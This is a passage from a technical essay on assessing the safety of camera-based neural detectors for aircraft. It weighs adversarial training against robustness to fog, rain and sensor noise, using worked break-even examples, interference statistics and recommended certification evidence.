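Aircraft of one type may also carry identical copies of a network, so an attack that works on one could work on all of them. GPS jamming can similarly affect many aircraft from a single source. Noëth (2026) reported in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* that suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace on 9 November 2026. The comparison is limited, because a radio transmitter reaches every receiver in range, while someone altering image data has to gain access to each aircraft or to software they share. Fog also affects every aircraft approaching the same airport.

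Another argument is that worst-case robustness limits some average-case failures. Suppose a detector is correct on image x and on every version of it within an ℓ∞ radius ε. For a random change δ, the chance of an error is then at most the chance that δ leaves that ball:

$$P[\,x+\delta\in E\,]\;\le\;P[\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty>\varepsilon\,]$$

Suppose a detector stays correct as long as no pixel value in a 1024 × 576 colour frame changes by more than 8 grey levels. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 1 grey level exceeds this limit in fewer than one frame in 100 million, so the detector is almost certain to stay correct. At about 2.5 levels, the noise used earlier to test EASA's stability formula, some values almost always exceed the limit, and the guarantee no longer applies. It also does not cover fog that brightens the picture by 40 levels. Adversarial training achieves the required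 robustness on only some images, so the guarantee is a reason to expect help mainly with weak noise.

### The case for separate evidence

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* concludes from its experiments that the two are independent, so a good score on one does not predict a good score on the other. The gains under noise show that they are not fully independent. But the losses in fog are an even stronger reason to test them separately, since a developer who relied on attack results alone could approve a detector that had become worse in bad weather.

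A safety assessment needs separate results for adversarial attacks and for weather, lighting and sensor degradation, whichever it puts first. Two sets of results cost more and still leave the developer with a choice if adversarial training improves one score and lowers the other. But to decide whether to use the training, the developer needs the error rates from both sets of tests, as well as the frequency and consequences of each kind of failure.

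### A break-even calculation

The figures in this example are invented. A runway detector encounters fog on 5% of approaches and an attack on a fraction q of them.

| Condition | Share of approaches | Missed runways, ordinary training | Missed runways, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Attack | q | 95% | 40% |

Adversarial training adds 0.05 × (0.05 − 0.02), or 0.0015, misses per approach because of fog. It prevents 0.95 − 0.40, or 0.55, misses per attacked approach. The two are equal when:

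$$q^{*}=\frac{0.05\times 0.03}{0.55}\approx 0.0027$$

Adversarial training therefore reduces total misses only if attacks occur on more than about 0.27% of approaches. In 100,000 approaches, it would cause 150 extra misses in fog, and it would prevent that many only if at least 273 of the approaches were attacked.

The break-even rate depends on factors the example leaves out. If adversarial training also raised the miss rate on the other 95% of approaches by 0.1 percentage points, the break-even rate would rise to about 0.45%. If a miss under attack were ten times as harmful as a miss in fog, the original rate would fall to 0.027%. A miss under attack might well be more harmful, since an attacker could time it for the worst moment, although a crew in fog is also less likely to notice an error by eye. A smaller training radius would probably reduce both the loss of performance in fog and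 the protection against attacks, so a developer should repeat the calculation for each radius.

#### When the operating conditions exclude fog

If the developer excludes fog from the operational design domain and the system switches itself off whenever fog is present, any harm adversarial training does to performance in fog no longer matters. The training is then a net benefit at any attack rate above zero, provided that it does no harm in clear air.

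A real system would not recognize every foggy approach. If it failed to recognize one in ten, there would be 0.00015 extra misses per approach, and the break-even rate would be 0.027%, or about one approach in 3,700.

The exclusion avoids 15 extra misses in every 10,000 approaches, but it leaves the crew without the system on 500 of them. That may be acceptable at an airport with a radio landing system. It makes much less sense if the camera system is meant to serve airports that have no such equipment, because the crew would most need its help in fog.

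### Why an attack has no stable frequency

The break-even rate is useful only if the assessor can compare it with an actual attack rate. GPS interference is the nearest aviation threat with good records, and its recorded rates fall on both sides of 0.27%. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025), from the airlines' international trade association, counted 0.77 reported events per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024, or about 0.08%. Business Today's *IATA sounds alert on GPS jamming spike* (2025) used flight data recorded by the aircraft and put GPS signal losses at 56 per 1,000 flights in 2024, or 5.6% if no flight had more than one. The true attack rate probably lies between these figures, because some signal losses are not attacks and crews do not report every attack.

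The rate also changes quickly. *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (Creamer Media, 2026) says that between 2023 and 2025 reported incidents of jamming rose by 67% and those of spoofing, in which a transmitter sends false position signals, rose by 193%. If attacks on cameras started at 0.1% of approaches and grew as fast as spoofing, they would pass the break-even rate within two years. An IATA official told Telangana Today that interference began in the Middle East, spread to Eastern Europe with the war in Ukraine, and now also occurs in India and Venezuela. Assessors can estimate next year's fog fairly well from the past 20 years of weather records, but they can't reliably predict interference in the next conflict from past incidents.

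These figures come from a threat that mostly isn't aimed at airliners, so they show how such a rate behaves rather than how often anyone would attack a camera. Deliberate attacks are even harder to predict, because the attacker can react to the defence. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting those attacks to fail. This makes the middle attack the most likely, so the ranking is no longer correct.

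The 95% and 40% in the table depend on the attacker as well as the detector, because an attacker who waits until success is nearly certain will attack less often but succeed more often than an impatient one. For example, adversarially trained networks resist attacks less well in fog, so the 40% would be too low if an attacker waited for fog.

Brown and Cox also give a numerical example in which secret defence plans do not solve the problem. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill 1 million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Splitting the defence is then better than defending only against B,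 even though B is more likely to succeed. It saves an expected 576,000 lives rather than 540,000.

Their recommendation is to choose the option with the smallest maximum loss over a range of plausible attack probabilities. For the runway detector, with attack rates from zero to an upper limit, the largest expected losses are:

| Highest plausible attack rate | Ordinary training, misses per 10,000 approaches | Adversarial training, misses per 10,000 approaches |
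|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.5 | 29 |
| 1% | 105 | 65 |

By this rule, ordinary training is better if the upper limit on the attack rate is 0.1%, and adversarial training is better if it is 1%. The assessor needs to be able to defend this limit, but no longer needs a best estimate of the rate. A very cautious limit will almost always lead the assessor to choose adversarial training, even if the fleet never meets an attack and the training makes its vision systems less accurate whenever there is fog.

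Security reviews avoid estimating how often attacks occur. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* requires that no remaining vulnerability can be exploited to cause an unacceptable effect. This suits a threat without a stable rate, but it does not let the developer compare a security gain with a known loss of performance in fog.

### Safeguards outside the network

The developer may be able to avoid the choice by handling one of the threats elsewhere in the aircraft.

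| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility limit | Fog, haze and heavy precipitation that airport instruments report | Patchy fog on the approach, glare, a dirty lens, sensor faults, attacks |
| Input monitor | Noise, blur, darkness and other changes that make an image unlike the training images | Harmful changes that its measurements do not register, including small attacks |
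| Second type of sensor | Failures that affect only the camera, including altered pixels | Conditions that degrade both sensors, attacks on both |

A visibility limit is the simplest safeguard, and it can work well because detectors often fail over a narrow range. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, average precision fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest of ten fog levels, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. A limit set slightly too low would therefore give little protection. Weather stations also measure conditions at the airport, not along the camera's line of sight. Estimating visibility from images might solve this problem, and *AIR-VIEW* (2025) provides aviation camera images for developing such methods.

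An input monitor checks the image itself, so it can respond to a dirty lens or a failing sensor. The monitors in the runway study by Dario and colleagues caught many errors but also discarded many correct answers. A monitor that relies on a simple measurement, such as contrast, can also miss differences that affect detection. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust that left images with nearly the same contrast, but one detector found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust.

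A monitor could also adjust the detector instead of rejecting the image. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether setting a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather can recover missed objects. It puts a statistical limit on the expected share of objects missed and reports the resulting increase in false alarms. Lowering a threshold can help only if the detector still produces a weak detection. In the dusk test, the detectors failed at every threshold, so a lower one would not have found anyone.

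#### Choosing a second sensor

A second sensor can catch a complete camera failure that the crew might otherwise miss, because an image with no detections looks the same to them whether the sky is empty or the detector has stopped working. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) notes that in snow and fog, camera detectors tend to miss objects, while detectors using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can report objects that are not there. A disagreement between the two could therefore warn the crew, though it would not show which sensor was right.

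*A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) reports that adding depth measurements to a drone's camera improved performance in fog by 46.7% on average. With visibility below 5 metres, the camera's confidence scores fell almost to zero, while the combined system's stayed between 0.80 and 0.91. However, these scores don't measure accuracy, and a sensor that works at a drone's short range may not detect a runway several kilometres away.

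The two sensors must also fail in different conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend thermal infrared for darkness, but it may add little in fog. After drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport, reports indicated that dense fog and light precipitation had made both visual and thermal cameras much less effective, according to the anti-drone fog study.

The choice of sensor changes the break-even rate. Suppose the system misses the runway only when both sensors do, and that their errors are otherwise unrelated. These figures are again invented:

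| Second sensor | Its miss rate in fog | Its miss rate when the camera is under attack | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.27% |
| Weak in fog, hard to attack | 30% | 1% | 8.2% |
| Strong in fog, attacked along with the camera | 1% | 50% | 0.005% |

If the aircraft has a second sensor that is hard to attack, adversarial training is rarely worth the performance lost in fog, and the developer can train the camera's network for weather. The camera needs its own resistance to attacks if the second sensor works well in fog but is easy to disrupt. GPS alone would be a doubtful second source, since an attacker might jam it while attacking the camera.

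### Searching for the worst realistic conditions

Weather tests usually measure average performance over chosen conditions, while attack tests search for the worst case. A developer can combine the two by searching for the weather and lighting that cause the largest error, within limits that an aircraft could meet. Robey and colleagues used such a search in training, but it is also useful for testing a finished system.

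Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers along a runway using a wing-mounted camera. Boeing required it to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. If c(t) is the distance from the centreline at time t and z is a list of settings such as time of day, cloud type and rain, the safety margin and the worst settings are:

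$$\rho(z)=1.5-\max_t |c(t)|,\qquad z^{*}=\arg\min_{z\in Z}\rho(z)$$

A run that strays by 1.2 metres has a margin of 0.3, and one that strays by 4 metres has a margin of −2.5. A search program can use the margin to identify which settings bring the aircraft closer to failure, even before it finds a failure. The set Z contains the realistic limits.

The researchers first ran more than 4,000 randomly sampled daytime runs in the X-Plane simulator. The aircraft started up to 8 metres off the centreline and had 10 seconds to reach the 1.5-metre band. It reached and stayed in the band in only 55.2% of runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. Supplying the controller with the true position eliminated the failures they retested, so the network had caused those failures.

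Some of the causes were predictable, such as dim light in the early morning, but others appeared only when conditions combined. At 8 a.m., TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did worse under the clear sky. The aircraft's shadow entered the picture in the afternoon, and the problem disappeared when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator. Testers who assumed that clear weather was the easy case would have missed this.

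Retraining on the same number of images, taken from varied conditions, raised the success rate to 82%. With a more evenly spread sample, it reached 83%, and only 0.6% of runs left the runway. These figures are far from what a certified system would need, and the network still failed where another runway crossed the aircraft's path. After retraining, the developer has to search for the worst conditions again, because they may have changed.

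#### Fog, sun and drops on the lens

For a landing camera, the search could vary fog density and the sun's position together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) mapped a driving detector's performance over both in a simulator and found that dense fog and low light degraded it significantly, especially when objects were partly hidden. Such a map shows how wide a range of conditions causes failure, which can't be determined from the single worst case alone.

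Random tests are particularly poor at finding a badly placed raindrop. Suppose a drop blurs a disc 40 pixels wide in a 1024 × 576 image, and the vision system misses a distant runway only if the disc covers the runway's centre. A randomly placed drop would cover it about once in 470 tries. A developer would need roughly 1,400 random placements for a 95% chance of testing that position at least once, while a search could move the drop towards the runway in a few steps. The case is realistic because the runway's touchdown area stays at nearly the same place in the image on a steady approach, so a drop that covered it would keep covering it until the drop moved.

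The limits on the search determine whether the failures it finds could happen in operation. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020) optimized simulated rain to cause errors and found that heavier, longer and brighter streaks did more harm. Without realistic limits, such a search would tend to produce rain that never occurs. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) searches for disturbances that are both likely and harmful, though for lidar rather than cameras. With this approach, an assessor could estimate how often the fleet would meet each failure and include that rate in the ordinary safety calculation.

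A weather search covers an attacker who waits for bad conditions but not one who alters pixels. To cover both, the developer can search over the weather z and the pixel change δ together:

$$\max_{z\in Z}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta,\,G(x,z)+\delta,\,y\big)$$

The simulator G adds weather to a clear scene x. Searching for the worst combination of weather and attack takes a lot of computation, since each weather setting needs its own attack. A developer might therefore find the worst weather first and then attack images from those settings, but this could miss milder weather in which the attack works better.

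### The evidence to request

Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, list the kinds of evidence NASA researchers consider necessary for learned aircraft components. They include tests at the limits of the operating conditions, resistance to both natural and adversarial changes, and any limitations of use. They deliberately leave open how much evidence is enough. For a runway detector, an assessor could start with these results:

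| Condition | How to state severity | Cases to include |
|---|---|---|
| Fog and haze | Visibility in metres | Several levels inside the operating limits, and levels just outside |
| Darkness | Loss of exposure, sun altitude | Dusk, and night with runway lights |
| Glare | Sun's height and its angle from the camera's direction | Wet and dry runways |
| Rain and lens dirt | Rainfall rate, size and opacity of the mark | Marks that cover the runway, found by search |
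| Sensor noise and compression | Noise in grey levels, data rate, packets lost | Noise added before compression |
| Attacks | Norm and radius, attacker's knowledge and access | Clear air, and the worst permitted weather |

For each row, the assessor needs the position errors and the number of missed runways, false boxes and rejected images at every severity. The developer should set the confidence threshold on clear images and then keep it fixed, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani did, because choosing a new one for each condition would give results that no aircraft could reproduce in flight.

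Physical units prevent a supplier from calling light mist "severe fog", but even visibility needs a definition. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) defines it as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so a fog that scatters or absorbs 0.8% of the light per metre has a visibility of about 375 metres. Under the 2% definition used earlier for the runway edge, the same fog has a visibility of 489 metres. The severity of blur and lens marks should also be measured relative to the size of the runway in the image. A blur 16 pixels long hardly matters for a runway 200 pixels wide but can erase one that is 7 pixels wide.

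Attack results need a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A claim of "robust at 8/255" is incomplete unless the supplier explains how an attacker could alter the image data and whether they would know the network's weights.

The results should come from the version that runs on the aircraft. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the FAA has told developers it is concerned about too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the deployed system. The FAA's list of characteristics to demonstrate includes the model's expected error and its sensitivity to input changes.

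If the developer used adversarial training, the assessor should also request the same results for an otherwise identical detector trained without it. The assessor can then repeat the break-even calculation with real numbers, using only the two sets of miss rates, a record of how often each kind of weather occurs on the intended routes, and an upper limit on the attack rate.

The tests must be large enough to detect a difference in miss rates between detectors. A developer needs about 600 independent foggy approaches for each detector to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% miss rate in fog from a 5% one at the usual 5% significance level. If fog occurs on 5% of approaches, that means recording about 12,000 flights, though both detectors could process the same recordings. Simulation will have to supply most of the severe cases, and the developer should check the simulated miss rates against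 the real recordings.
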